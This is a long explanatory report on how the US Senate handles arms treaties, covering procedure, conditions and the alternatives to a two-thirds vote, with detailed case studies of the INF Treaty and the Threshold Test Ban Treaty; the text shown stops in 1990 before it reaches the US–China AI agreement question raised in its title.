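# The US Senate and arms treaties: from signature to entry into force, and whether a US–China AI agreement could skip the Senate

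## How a signed treaty becomes binding on the United States

In the United States, a treaty is an international agreement that the President makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, as Article II of the Constitution requires. In international law, the word covers any legally binding agreement between states, whichever branch of a government approved it. The United States has made most of its major arms treaties under Article II. Whether an agreement with China on artificial intelligence would also need the Senate's approval depends on its legal form, and first on whether the two governments intend it to be legally binding.

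Signing a treaty ends the negotiation but does not bind the United States. The Senate then votes on whether to give its "advice and consent". The President ratifies the treaty, although people often say the Senate does, and may decline to ratify it even after the Senate has voted in favour.

### The steps in order

After signature, the Secretary of State sends the text to the President with a detailed analysis, and the President sends both to the Senate with a letter requesting its consent. No deadline applies to this submission. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) notes that the gap after signature may be considerable, "as much for bureaucratic as for substantive or political reasons".

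The Senate refers every treaty to its Foreign Relations Committee, the only committee that can recommend for or against it. The committee holds hearings, mostly with State Department witnesses. A simple treaty may need only one hearing, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997, took 14 days of hearings. The committee then votes on whether to report the treaty, meaning to send it to the full Senate. When it reports a treaty, it includes a draft resolution of ratification, which is the text senators vote on, and normally a written report.

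A reported treaty goes on the Executive Calendar, the Senate's list of treaties and nominations ready for the floor, and must stay there for a day. The majority leader then moves to take it up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the leader can word and time this motion so that it allows no debate, which prevents opponents from filibustering it. Under the full procedure, senators first consider the treaty's text and may propose changes to it. On a later day, they consider the resolution of ratification, to which they may attach conditions. Senators often agree unanimously to skip the first stage. Almost every earlier question is decided by simple majority, but the final vote requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting.

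If the resolution passes, the State Department prepares an instrument of ratification, a document that names the treaty and summarises the Senate's action. The President signs two copies, and the Secretary of State countersigns them and adds the seal of the United States. This completes ratification at home, but the treaty binds no party until it enters into force. A treaty between two states usually enters into force when they exchange their instruments, or a fixed time afterwards. A treaty among many states usually enters into force once a specified number of them have deposited their instruments at an agreed place.

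### Who can stop a treaty, and at what cost

The President can stop a treaty most easily by not submitting it to the Senate, which cannot act on a text it has not received. A new President can also decline to submit a treaty that a predecessor signed. Once a treaty is before the Senate, the President cannot withdraw it without the Senate's agreement, but can make it pointless to proceed by announcing that they will not ratify it.

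The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee then decides, in consultation with the senior member of the minority party, whether to hold hearings and when to vote. The State Department gives the committee a ranked list of the treaties it wants, and the committee usually gives the list great weight, but the chairman does not have to follow it. The full Senate can take a treaty from the committee by passing a discharge resolution. A single objection delays such a resolution by a day, according to *Treaties*, a chapter of the Senate's manual of precedents from the Government Publishing Office. Custom is the greater obstacle, since senators very rarely use such resolutions, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Executive Calendar* notes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, reached the floor after the Senate discharged the committee.

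A majority leader can undo the committee's work on a reported treaty by giving it no floor time until the Congress ends, an advantage the chairman lacks. Bills that have not passed lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, but a treaty remains before the Senate until senators approve it or send it back. Under Rule XXX of the U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate*, however, proceedings on a treaty end with each Congress and resume in the next "as if no proceedings had previously been had thereon". A treaty still in committee stays there, while one that the committee has reported but the Senate has not finished returns to the committee, which must report it again before the floor can consider it.

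Under Rule XXX, therefore, a treaty does not expire, but the Senate may have to repeat its work on it. The committee reported the Genocide Convention favourably five times between its arrival in the Senate in 1949 and the Senate's consent in 1986. The committee reported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, but the Senate did not finish debating it, and the committee held further hearings in 1997 before the Senate consented. A treaty with no prospects can also remain pending for decades until the Senate returns it to the President, as it did with 17 treaties in a single resolution in October 2000.

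A single senator can easily delay a treaty. The shortened procedure needs unanimous consent, so one objection brings back the full reading of the text and the waiting days. Opponents can also prolong debate with a filibuster. To end it, the Senate must vote for cloture, which limits debate to 30 more hours and requires three-fifths of all its members, or 60 when every seat is filled. With all 100 senators voting, a treaty needs 67 votes to pass, so one with enough support to pass can normally overcome a filibuster too. The delay can still matter near the end of a session, when supporters may run out of time. In 1992 Senate leaders feared this would happen to START I, a US–Soviet treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons, and obtained cloture by 87 votes to 6.

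A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 vote, and fewer can if some are absent. In March 1920 the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany, received 49 votes in favour and 35 against, seven short of what it needed. To defeat a treaty this way, opponents must vote in public and take responsibility for a visible breach with a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service found that, up to 2001, the Senate almost always preferred to leave a doomed treaty without a vote. A defeat is not necessarily final. The treaty goes back to the committee at the end of the Congress unless the Senate resolves to return it to the president, and senators can also reconsider it at once. In June 1978 a tax convention with the United Kingdom failed with 49 votes in favour and 32 against, but the Senate approved it four days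 later by 82 to 5.

After the Senate votes, the President or the other government can still refuse to ratify the treaty. Either may find the Senate's conditions unacceptable. Tax treaties that the United States signed with Thailand in 1965 and Brazil in 1967 never entered into force for this reason.

Most treaties meet none of these obstacles. In the last minutes of the Congress that ended in 1998, the Senate consented to 30 treaties in a single vote. Nobody wanted to debate those treaties, but an arms treaty with a rival power is seldom so uncontroversial.

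### What the Senate can attach to its consent

The Senate can attach terms to its consent to a treaty, and has done so since 1795, when it accepted the Jay Treaty with Great Britain on condition that part of one article be suspended. The word "condition" covers all such terms, but senators also use it more narrowly for instructions to the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains how the types of condition differ in legal effect.

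| Type | Legal effect | Role of the other party in a two-state treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Changes what the treaty obliges the United States to do, without changing the text | Must accept it |
| Understanding | States how the United States reads a term, without altering the obligation | Need not accept it, but may argue that it is really a reservation |
| Declaration | Gives the Senate's position on a matter the treaty raises, or on the treaty's status in US law | None |
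| Condition (narrow sense) or proviso | Requires the President to do something, such as certify a fact, report or consult | Usually none |

For instance, when the Senate consented to a treaty on incendiary weapons, it reserved a US right to use them where this would reduce civilian casualties. This was a reservation because the treaty would otherwise have forbidden such use. When the Senate recorded that "armed conflict" in a convention on nuclear terrorism does not include riots, it adopted an understanding. Other states may look at the substance rather than the label and treat a US "understanding" that narrows a central obligation as a reservation.

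An amendment to the treaty's text is more drastic than a reservation because it means reopening the negotiation. The President can ratify a treaty subject to a reservation, but cannot ratify a text that the Senate has changed until the other side agrees to the change.

Doubts about these labels peaked in 1979 over SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Eugene Rostow, a former dean of Yale Law School, told the Foreign Relations Committee that a reservation had "the same effect as a letter from my mother". The committee responded by sorting its conditions into three categories: those that did not need to be communicated to the Soviet government, those that required formal notice to it, and those that required its explicit agreement. The Secretary of State confirmed that all three kinds would bind the President equally. The Senate never voted on SALT II, but it used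 the same categories in 1988 for the INF Treaty, which banned a class of US and Soviet missiles.

Senators add conditions to a treaty by simple majority, which gives opponents another way to block it. With a majority, they can attach a reservation that the other government will not accept, and then vote for the treaty themselves. This takes more votes than the 34 that defeat a treaty outright, but the treaty fails later, when the other government rejects the reservation.

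### The wait, and what a signature means during it

The time from signature to entry into force has three intervals, which must be measured separately to show who delayed a treaty. The President controls the first, from signature to submission. The committee chairman and the majority leader mainly control the second, from submission to the Senate vote, although a President who shows no interest can lengthen it. In the third, from the vote to entry into force, the President ratifies the treaty and the other side completes its own procedure, which may include a legislative vote.

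A signature has some legal force before ratification. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international code on how states make and end treaties, bars a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. It also covers a state that has ratified a treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force, as long as the delay is not undue. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, but the executive branch regards it as generally reflecting customary international law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice. The Congressional Research Service notes disagreement about how far it does.

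This duty requires much less than complying with the treaty. A state that has signed a treaty capping its missiles need not start dismantling them, though an act that made the cap unachievable might breach the duty. Governments have sometimes promised more. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate put off SALT II indefinitely, but in May 1982 President Reagan said that the United States would not undercut existing strategic arms agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The Foreign Relations Committee then proposed a joint resolution to give this policy the force of law. A Judiciary subcommittee objected that the resolution would impose treaty obligations without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

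Governments can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it is in force. The United States and Cuba signed a maritime boundary treaty in December 1977 and agreed to apply it for two years from January 1978. The Senate debated the treaty but took no final action. The two governments repeatedly renewed the arrangement, including for a period beginning in 1998. Under US law, provisional application is itself an executive agreement, which the President must normally have independent authority to make.

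### The routes that avoid the two-thirds vote

Unlike an executive agreement, a treaty needs the Senate's consent before it can bind the United States (Mulligan, *International Law and Agreements*, 2018). Both are equally binding in international law. Some executive agreements carry out a treaty the Senate has already consented to. Three other routes need no two-thirds Senate vote at any stage.

A congressional-executive agreement is a binding international agreement that simple majorities in both houses of Congress authorise beforehand or approve afterwards. Courts have upheld these agreements, chiefly for trade, and Congress has also used them for some arms control measures.

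A sole executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the President makes on his own constitutional authority, for example as commander in chief. It is the quickest binding route but the weakest in domestic law, since case law suggests that it cannot override an act of Congress. Federal statute also restricts its use for arms limits.

A political commitment is a written or oral promise between governments that they do not intend to be binding under international law. It does not need a vote in either house of Congress, although the executive must report the more important commitments to Congress. A later President can abandon a political commitment without breaking a treaty.

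## The INF Treaty, approved in under six months

President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and required the two countries to destroy about 2,600 of them. Each side could also inspect the other's missile sites at short notice and keep inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The Senate had not approved a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union since 1972. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, according to the Department of Defense.

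The Congressional Research Service's dates for the INF Treaty's submission, committee report and Senate vote match those in the Senate's own papers. *Executive Calendar* (Hackett, 1988) lists the committee's report on 14 April. *Vote 586*, an entry in Voteview's database of congressional roll calls, records the Senate's approval by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May. The treaty entered into force 176 days after it was signed.

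| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Signature to submission | 8 December 1987 to 25 January 1988 | 48 |
| Submission to Senate vote | 25 January to 27 May 1988 | 123 |
| Senate vote to entry into force | 27 May to 1 June 1988 | 5 |

Reagan could hardly have submitted the treaty much sooner. The Senate adjourned two weeks after the signing and reconvened on 25 January, the day he sent it. Most of the wait was in the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee took 80 days to report the treaty, floor debate opened 33 days later, on 17 May, and the debate and votes took the last ten days.

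### The hearings and the quarrel over the ABM Treaty

Three Senate committees examined the treaty: Foreign Relations, Armed Services, and Intelligence. Reagan told the Senate in a message that administration witnesses had appeared at more than 70 formal hearings and answered over 1,300 written questions (Reagan Library, 1988). The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2 on 30 March. The two opponents were the Republicans Jesse Helms and Larry Pressler, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2*). Helms had prepared more than 30 changes to the treaty and promised to try again on the floor.

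Few senators opposed the INF Treaty itself. The harder argument, over who could decide what it meant, came from a dispute about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. That treaty allowed each side one fixed missile-defence site and barred both from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop such defences, including some in space. Critics said it would break the ABM Treaty. The administration replied that the text was ambiguous about systems using different physical principles from those of 1972, and that the negotiating record supported a broader reading.

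The Senate does not usually see a treaty's full negotiating record, so it relies on the administration's witnesses to explain what the text means. If the administration was right about the ABM Treaty, senators could consent to a treaty on one understanding and a later President could apply another, citing documents the senators had never read. Two Democratic senators, Sam Nunn and Carl Levin, led the Senate in obtaining the ABM negotiating record. Nunn concluded that it contradicted the administration's claim.

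Democrats held the Senate majority in 1988 and did not want to repeat the experience, so they demanded the INF negotiating record too. The administration gave them access to all 31 bound volumes. A member of the US negotiating team, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), doubted that any senator ever read them. The Foreign Relations Committee did not want such requests to become routine, because negotiators might speak less freely if they expected the Senate to read every exchange.

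### The spring dispute over inspections

In April 1988 the Soviet officers responsible for carrying out the treaty began to contest its inspection rules. Nine disagreements emerged, and some senators accused Moscow of going back on the treaty before it was in force. Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, also wanted to know whether the ban covered missiles carrying weapons not yet developed, since the ABM quarrel had arisen from the same kind of uncertainty. Senate leaders delayed the floor debate until the administration could settle these points with the Soviet government.

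Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met in Geneva on 11 and 12 May. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Settle All INF Snags* that the United States won most of the arguments. American inspectors could enter every building within the agreed boundary of a site, and the Soviets could not veto their use of equipment such as cameras. The United States appears to have dropped a request to inspect individual missile stages inside their shipping canisters, after the Soviets called such inspections dangerous. It refused to destroy some Pershing missiles stored on its territory, because they belonged to West Germany.

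Shultz announced that everything was settled, but the Soviets then reopened one item. The original inspection rules would have let US inspectors see a different missile, probably a new one, made in the same plant as the banned SS-20. Negotiators worked through the night on a 66-centimetre difference in canister length, and amended the document by telephone after a copy had reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times, in *Announcement From Shultz Was Premature*, also found that the US Army had caused one of the nine disputes. A map given to the Soviets had wrongly placed a major highway inside an Army depot, and the Army wanted the boundary redrawn so inspections would not close the road. The United States withdrew the request when the Soviets asked for a concession in return.

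The two governments recorded the results in documents dated 12 May, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published. An agreed minute dealt with inspections. On future weapons, the governments agreed in an exchange of diplomatic notes that the treaty would cover any missile of the banned range tested or deployed to carry a device designed to damage or destroy a target, whatever its technology. This left the treaty's text unchanged, so the negotiation did not have to start again. The Senate later made its consent conditional on Soviet agreement that these documents had the same force as the treaty. The two governments exchanged notes confirming this on 28 May, the day after the vote.

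The former negotiator in The Foreign Service Journal saw much of this as election-year politics. He thought Democrats wanted the treaty but did not want Republicans to take all the credit, so they presented it as flawed and needing their repairs. That motive is plausible, but the flaws were real. Shevardnadze described the disagreements as serious problems that needed political decisions, and the Soviet government had raised most of them. Settling them in May delayed the treaty by only a few days.

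### The floor fight

Helms first challenged the treaty's validity, arguing that Gorbachev had no authority to sign it because he led the Communist Party and was not an official of the Soviet government. The Senate rejected his challenge on 18 May by 91 votes to 6, as Voteview's *Vote 565* records.

He and a few other conservatives then tried to amend the text, and Moscow would have had to accept any changes. Several of their proposals kept the missile limits but would have delayed the treaty until some other condition was met. The Senate voted to table each one, which kills an amendment without a direct vote on it.

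| What would have had to happen first | Sponsor | Vote to table | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President certifies that the Soviet Union is complying with SALT II | Symms | 89–8 | Voteview, Vote 570 |
| The President certifies that NATO has supplies for 15 days of conventional defence | Humphrey | 73–8 | Voteview, Vote 571 |
| The President certifies that Soviet reports on SS-20 missiles are accurate | Helms | 81–13 | Voteview, Vote 572 |
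| Both countries ratify a treaty reducing long-range nuclear arms | Humphrey | 81–5 | Voteview, Vote 574 |

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, did better with a more technical proposal to ban the production of any missile stage that looked like, or could replace, a stage of a banned missile. The Soviet Union made its long-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed, in the same plant as the banned SS-20, and the two looked very similar. Voteview records that the Senate tabled his amendment 68 to 26. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*, no attempt to change the text won more than 26 votes.

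The opponents could still prolong the debate. On 24 May the majority leader, Robert Byrd, and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, filed a motion to limit it. Helms conceded the next day that he was "licked", and the Senate turned to the resolution of ratification.

The closest votes concerned the Senate's power over the treaty's interpretation. On 26 May the Senate voted 72 to 27, with 20 Republicans in favour, to adopt Byrd's compromise version of a condition drafted by Joseph Biden. Pete Wilson, a California Republican, then proposed that no interpretation should bind the United States unless it bound the Soviet Union equally. Byrd thought this would cancel the condition, and the Senate tabled the proposal by only 53 to 45. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried twice the next day to soften the condition and lost 67 to 30 and 64 to 33.

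The final vote followed that day. Helms, Wallop and two other Republicans, Gordon Humphrey and Steve Symms, voted against the treaty, as did one Democrat, Ernest Hollings. With 98 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes and received 93.

### The condition on interpretation

The Byrd-Biden condition requires the United States to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the President and the Senate shared when the Senate consented. That understanding is based first on the treaty's text and the resolution of ratification, and second on the authoritative statements that the President and his representatives made to the Senate about what the text meant. The United States may not adopt a different interpretation unless the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a statute. If there was no common understanding, US law determines how the treaty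 is interpreted.

Committee testimony therefore gained lasting legal weight. A future administration could not override it by citing the negotiating record, as Reagan's lawyers had tried to do with the ABM Treaty.

Reagan objected to the condition but ratified the treaty anyway. He exchanged the instruments of ratification in Moscow on 1 June and sent his protest nine days later. He argued that the Senate was ranking statements by US officials above sources that international law treats as fundamental, including both parties' intentions and later conduct. He said a treaty could then have one meaning abroad and another at home, leaving the United States under restrictions that did not apply to the other side. He also denied that a condition in a resolution of ratification could change the President's constitutional powers. But he accepted that Presidents must respect understandings reached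 with the Senate, and said he did not intend to change the interpretation of the INF Treaty that his officials had presented.

The Bush and Clinton administrations accepted the condition's principles, and Clinton's returned to the original reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. The Senate repeated the condition in its resolutions on all the major arms control agreements of the next decade and declared that it applied to every treaty.

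One of the condition's clauses later gave the executive an argument for avoiding the Senate's two-thirds vote. In 1996 the Clinton administration wanted to change a treaty on conventional forces in Europe through an agreement approved by simple majorities in both houses. Justice Department lawyers pointed out that the condition allowed a statute to alter the agreed interpretation of a treaty. The Senate insisted on its two-thirds vote, and the administration gave way. When the Senate approved the change in 1997, it added wording to the condition to rule out that argument. Since the INF Treaty, the Senate has also declared that future arms control agreements should take the form of treaties.

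### Why the Senate acted quickly

Reagan's reputation as a conservative made the treaty hard for Republicans to oppose. Almost all Democrats favoured it, so only Republicans could have supplied the 34 votes needed to defeat it, and just four of them voted no. Dole was prepared to cut off debate by conservative Republicans to get it through. But having a Republican President was not enough to advance every arms treaty. On 20 May 1988, the same Senate calendar listed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, another agreement with the Soviet Union, which the committee had reported almost 15 months earlier.

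The inspection rules also won support. As the hearings began, Halsted, a former spokesman for the US arms control agency, published *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, an article that called the rules a major reason for the treaty's popularity with the public. Time reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators the treaty was "adequately verifiable". The rules probably added votes, but their detail gave the two sides more to disagree about, and they held up the debate in May.

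The evidence that the Senate's observer group helped is weaker. Dole and Byrd created the Arms Control Observer Group in January 1985, partly because the Senate had not approved three arms treaties signed in the 1970s. Its members, drawn from both parties, joined US delegations at the talks, advised the negotiators and reported back to the Senate. Supporters hoped that senators who had followed a negotiation would be more willing to approve the result. FAS's *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* acknowledges that the group's influence is difficult to demonstrate, because both parties favoured arms control in those years. The article also says, incorrectly, that every original member voted for the INF Treaty. Wallop, a founding member, voted against it, and Nunn, another founder, was among those who held it up in May. Senators could use the expertise they gained in the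 group to question a treaty as well as to defend it.

The summit deadline best explains the pace of the last two weeks. Reagan was due to meet Gorbachev in Moscow on 29 May, and senators from both parties wanted him to bring the approved treaty. Alan Cranston, a Democrat, said Reagan should not go "empty-handed", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Debate Opens on Mid-Range Missile Treaty*. Ted Stevens, a Republican, urged the Senate to work nights and weekends. The former negotiator recalled fears that the election would push the vote into 1989, and credited the summit with preventing that delay. As many as 90 senators had already expressed support, so the deadline did not create the majority.

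The deadline also gave the Democrats leverage over the President's party. After Wilson's amendment, Byrd warned that Reagan would not have his treaty in time for the summit if Republicans kept making such proposals. Missing the date would have hurt them more than him. The Los Angeles Times, in *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*, concluded that the administration accepted the Democrats' language on interpretation in exchange for quick approval.

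The summit also shortened the final interval, because it gave the two leaders a fixed occasion to exchange the instruments of ratification. Both governments had prepared to start quickly. The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, had begun its review in January, as the Senate hearings opened, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*. The director of the US inspection agency ordered practice inspections at all 31 US sites to begin on 7 April, seven weeks before the Senate vote, according to FAS's *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*.

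## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, sixteen years from signature to force

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It barred both countries from underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. A 1963 treaty had already banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took more than 16 years to enter into force, compared with less than six months for the INF Treaty.

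| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Signature to submission | 3 July 1974 to 29 July 1976 | 757 |
| Submission to Senate vote | 29 July 1976 to 25 September 1990 | 5,171 |
| Senate vote to entry into force | 25 September to 11 December 1990 | 77 |

For much of the 14 years that the treaty was before the Senate, the President either preferred a different agreement or wanted to renegotiate this one, so the Senate did not cause all of the delay.

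### The limit and the companion treaty

The two governments drafted the treaty quickly to have it ready for a summit. Participants recall the talks lasting anywhere from three to five weeks. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the deputy US negotiator, Ifft, recalls that Washington told his delegation to expect a few days of "technical discussions". State Department and arms control officials wanted a low limit and the Defense Department a higher one, so the negotiators left Nixon and Brezhnev to set the number.

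The 150-kiloton limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries had been testing above it, although critics thought it too high to matter. According to Ifft, the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above the limit between 1972 and 1976, and the United States at least 13.

The treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union used them to put out oil-well fires and explore for minerals, and was considering using them to dig a canal that would carry water south from northern rivers. But a device that digs a canal uses the same technology as a weapon, so an exemption would have let either side test large weapons by calling the tests peaceful. With the summit approaching, Ifft and a colleague agreed with a Soviet negotiator late one night to recommend a separate treaty on peaceful explosions. None of them had instructions to do so,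 but both governments accepted the idea.

President Ford and Brezhnev signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty on 28 May 1976. It set the same 150-kiloton limit for any single explosion, and allowed groups of explosions to total 1,500 kilotons. The negotiators classified nuclear explosions by location to avoid having to judge their purpose. Explosions at a government's declared weapons test sites counted as weapons tests, and all others counted as peaceful. When a group of explosions exceeded 150 kilotons in total, the other side could send observers with instruments to measure each one.

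This second negotiation, which FAS says took six sessions over 18 months, accounts for the two years before the first treaty went to the Senate. The Ford White House said it had not sought ratification earlier because the first treaty would have been incomplete without the second, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. Ford sent both treaties to the Senate on 29 July 1976, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and lost the presidential election that November.

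### The hearings of 1977

President Carter wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, but he still asked the Senate to approve the two treaties. The Foreign Relations Committee held four days of hearings on them between July and September 1977. The committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977) contains the transcript.

Paul Warnke, who directed the US arms control agency, had just returned from talks in Geneva with the Soviet Union and Britain on a full test ban. He told the committee that the 150-kiloton limit would be a hedge if those talks took longer than he hoped. He said the treaties would also set useful precedents, because Moscow had agreed to exchange data about its test sites and to admit observers. He warned that failure to ratify them might make the Soviet government doubt that the United States was a reliable negotiating partner.

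Senators pressed Warnke on whether the United States could detect cheating. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, asked whether it could do so beyond doubt, and Warnke replied that complete certainty was impossible. Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, conceded that the United States could not be sure whether a test near the limit was above or below it. In a closed session in August, Sayre Stevens of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said the greatest risk was tests slightly over the limit, which would bring little advantage. He said he had "fairly high confidence" that the agency could monitor compliance. Glenn told Stevens that he would vote against anything that could not be verified, and Stevens assured him that these treaties could be.

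Glenn and several other senators still expected to vote for the treaties. Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, promised his support but thought the limit was too high to restrain either country's weapons programme much. Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican, urged the committee to report the treaties quickly.

The Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists, which normally supported arms control, opposed the treaties, and Glenn put several of their criticisms to the CIA. Critics argued that the limit was unrelated to what instruments could detect, and that the treaties set no timetable for lowering it. They also feared that other countries would use "peaceful" explosions as cover for developing weapons, as India's test of May 1974 had suggested they might. Supporters of nuclear testing disliked the treaties because they thought a partial limit would lead to a full ban.

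The treaties therefore had few committed supporters outside the government, and the Senate did not vote on them under Carter. The hearings do not show that 34 senators would have voted no. The administration was negotiating a full ban that would make the limit redundant, so neither the Senate nor the White House had much reason to use floor time on the treaties.

### How a seismic reading becomes a yield

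Under the original treaty, each side was to monitor the other from outside its territory. The United States recorded the seismic waves from a Soviet test at distant stations and measured their magnitude. It then had to convert that magnitude into kilotons. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, the usual conversion has this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of b determines how fast magnitude rises with yield. The value of a depends on how strongly the surrounding rock passes the explosion's energy into the ground and how well the earth carries the signal to the recording station. The CIA estimated Soviet yields by comparing Soviet signals with those from US tests whose yields it knew.

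That comparison was misleading because the ground differed. The rock at the main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, was harder than the rock at the Nevada Test Site and absorbed less of the blast. A Soviet test therefore produced a stronger signal than a US test of the same yield, and an equation based on Nevada overestimated the Soviet yield.

A small difference in magnitude has a large effect on the yield estimate. If b is 0.75, a typical value, doubling the yield raises the magnitude by 0.75 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.23. An uncorrected difference of 0.23 between the two sites would make a lawful 150-kiloton test look like a 300-kiloton violation.

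The CIA witnesses distinguished this geological bias, which pushes every estimate for a site in the same direction, from random error, which scatters estimates above and below the true yield. Accurate data from the site could in theory remove almost all the bias. The committee deleted the CIA's figures for both errors from the published hearings, but the later dispute gives some idea of their size. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, US specialists had put some Soviet tests at about 300 kilotons before officials corrected for the bias in 1977. If those tests were at the limit, the earlier estimates were twice the true yields.

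The original treaty included a partial remedy. Each side would give the other the yield, depth, time and location of two past tests from each geologically distinct area of its test sites, along with details of the rock. American analysts could have used these data to adjust their equation to suit Soviet ground. But the two governments would exchange the data only when they exchanged their instruments of ratification. By delaying ratification because it was unsure of Soviet yields, the United States went without information that would have reduced its uncertainty.

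### Whether Moscow kept to the limit

The limit was due to apply from 31 March 1976, but neither side had ratified the treaty by then. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* records that each government separately announced that year that it would observe the limit until ratification. For more than 14 years, the two countries were pledged to follow the treaty's main rule without the data exchange meant to support it.

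The negotiators knew that even the country conducting a test could not predict its yield exactly. They agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, although the other side could ask for consultations. The executive branch included this understanding in the public record it submitted to the Senate.

In July 1977 Warnke told the committee that he had no indication of Soviet cheating. Accusations soon appeared, often through leaks to conservative newspaper columnists. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, argued that repeated large tests at one part of the Semipalatinsk site strongly suggested violations. It accused the Carter administration of lowering its yield estimates to avoid confronting Moscow. Government scientists could not settle the matter because the same readings were consistent with yields above or below 150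 kilotons.

The scientific evidence later favoured the lower estimates. British seismologists had calculated smaller yields than their American colleagues because they allowed better for the hard rock at Semipalatinsk. According to Ifft, US specialists accepted after years of argument that the British figures were more accurate. Politics may still have affected how officials used the estimates.

By 1990 US analysts knew more about the Soviet sites and had calibrated their methods with measurements made there. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation. The committee thought the record was consistent with either full compliance or a few slight excesses, which it doubted would have had any military purpose. The United States may also have exceeded the limit by accident,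 though Ifft considers it unclear how often.

### Reagan's terms and the joint experiment

President Reagan ended Carter's talks on a full test ban, but by 1986 Gorbachev was pressing him to revive them. Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on testing, and eventually an end to it, if the two governments first improved verification of the two existing treaties. Gorbachev accepted the offer.

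The Foreign Relations Committee reported the treaties to the full Senate in early 1987, but the Senate did not vote on them then. Talks on new verification rules began in Geneva later that year. American negotiators wanted to measure Soviet explosions at the test site instead of relying on distant seismic stations.

The US version of this method was called CORRTEX. Technicians drilled a second hole near the one holding the nuclear device and lowered a coaxial cable into it. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly the undamaged part shortened. Very close to a nuclear explosion, the speed of the shock wave depends on the yield, whereas the speed of ordinary sound waves does not depend on their source. Engineers call the method hydrodynamic measurement because rock under such extreme pressure behaves like a fluid.

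To try it out, each government allowed the other to measure one of its tests. In this Joint Verification Experiment, a Soviet team monitored an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and an American team monitored one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both governments were satisfied with the results. In October the Senate Intelligence Committee thought an agreement was possible before Reagan left office in January, but negotiations continued for another year and a half. President Bush and Gorbachev signed new protocols to both treaties on 1 June 1990.

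### What the new protocols added

The new protocols gave the monitoring side more access to tests with higher planned yields. Above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site and collect data on the rock. Above 50 kilotons, it could also make hydrodynamic measurements and use seismic stations inside the testing country. The rock data would improve the seismic estimates of yield, and the hydrodynamic measurements would provide an independent check. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected the seismic stations to add little.

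The inspections also made deliberate cheating harder. A country can weaken the seismic signal from a nuclear test by detonating the device in a large underground cavity. In an American experiment, a device of about a kiloton in a salt cavity produced a signal 70 times weaker than normal. But doing the same for a yield in the tens of kilotons would require a cavity of millions of cubic feet.

To hide a 300-kiloton test under the original rules, a country had to make it look like one of 150 kilotons. Under the new rules, it would have to make the test look like one of about 35 kilotons to avoid an inspection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that a cavity suitable for hiding such a test would take years to build and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet Union could still test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States being certain of it.

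### The Senate's decision in 1990

Bush sent the new protocols to the Senate on 28 June. The 1987 committee report had lapsed when that Congress ended, so the Foreign Relations Committee had to report the treaties again. It held hearings on 17 July, 31 July and 13 September, according to its *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion treaties with the U.S.S.R* (1990).

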